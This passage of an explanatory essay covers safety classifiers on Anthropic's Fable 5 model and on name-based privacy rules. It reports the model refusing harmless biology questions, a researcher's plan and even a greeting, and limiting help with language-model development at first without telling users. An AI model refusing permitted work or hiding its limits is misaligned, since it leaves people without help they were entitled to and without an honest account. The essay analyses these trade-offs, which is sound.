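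These rates are far above the 0.05% for the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but the two systems had different purposes. The earlier classifiers were built to detect help with weapons, while Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It had concluded that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not want to delay the release for other users while it refined the classifier. Most refusals of biology questions therefore followed the rule, even when the questions were harmless. The refusal of Patro's plan is harder to justify, and refusing a greeting was plainly an error.

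In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, and users could ask about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no figure for recall, so it is unknown whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

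Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic points out that legitimate research often resembles dangerous work. For example, the developers of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. The company therefore has the classifier block some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. It also has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with less restrictive safeguards, which can help when the wording of a request doesn't show whether the work is legitimate.

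Users could see the biology fallbacks, but Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced language models, at first without showing users when this happened. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised and made these limits visible, but warned that false alarms might increase as it refined the classifiers.

### When the rule protects a person

Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever the user calls the substance, so a topic classifier often does not need the name. The name does matter for a claim that someone murdered two of his sons. This was false and damaging when ChatGPT said it about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but it is true of some convicted murderers. A classifier that recognises only the topic cannot distinguish these cases.

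More training examples would probably not solve this. Anthropic could generate plenty of text about chemical weapons because language models are trained on a lot of chemistry. Their training data contains little or nothing about most private people, so the examples generated for one of them might share only the name. The classifier would then mainly learn to recognise the name, and would have the same problems with variants and namesakes as before.

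A topic classifier could still reduce the harm that a name rule does. A developer might combine the two and block a protected name only in answers that accuse somebody of a crime. A teacher could then sort a class list that includes a David Mayer, and the rule could match more spellings without refusing as many people. If a loose name rule flagged 1,000 harmless requests and 2% of them led to an answer with an accusation, the combined rule would refuse 20 of those requests.

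The remaining 20 would include the hardest cases, such as a journalist asking about a namesake who really was convicted. The classifier can detect the accusation, but only a detail such as a town or date can show which man the journalist means.

CNIL prefers general rules for private individuals to blacklists, but these rules have the same limit. If a private citizen shares a name with a convicted politician, the system must identify which of them the user is asking about before it can determine whether the rule applies.
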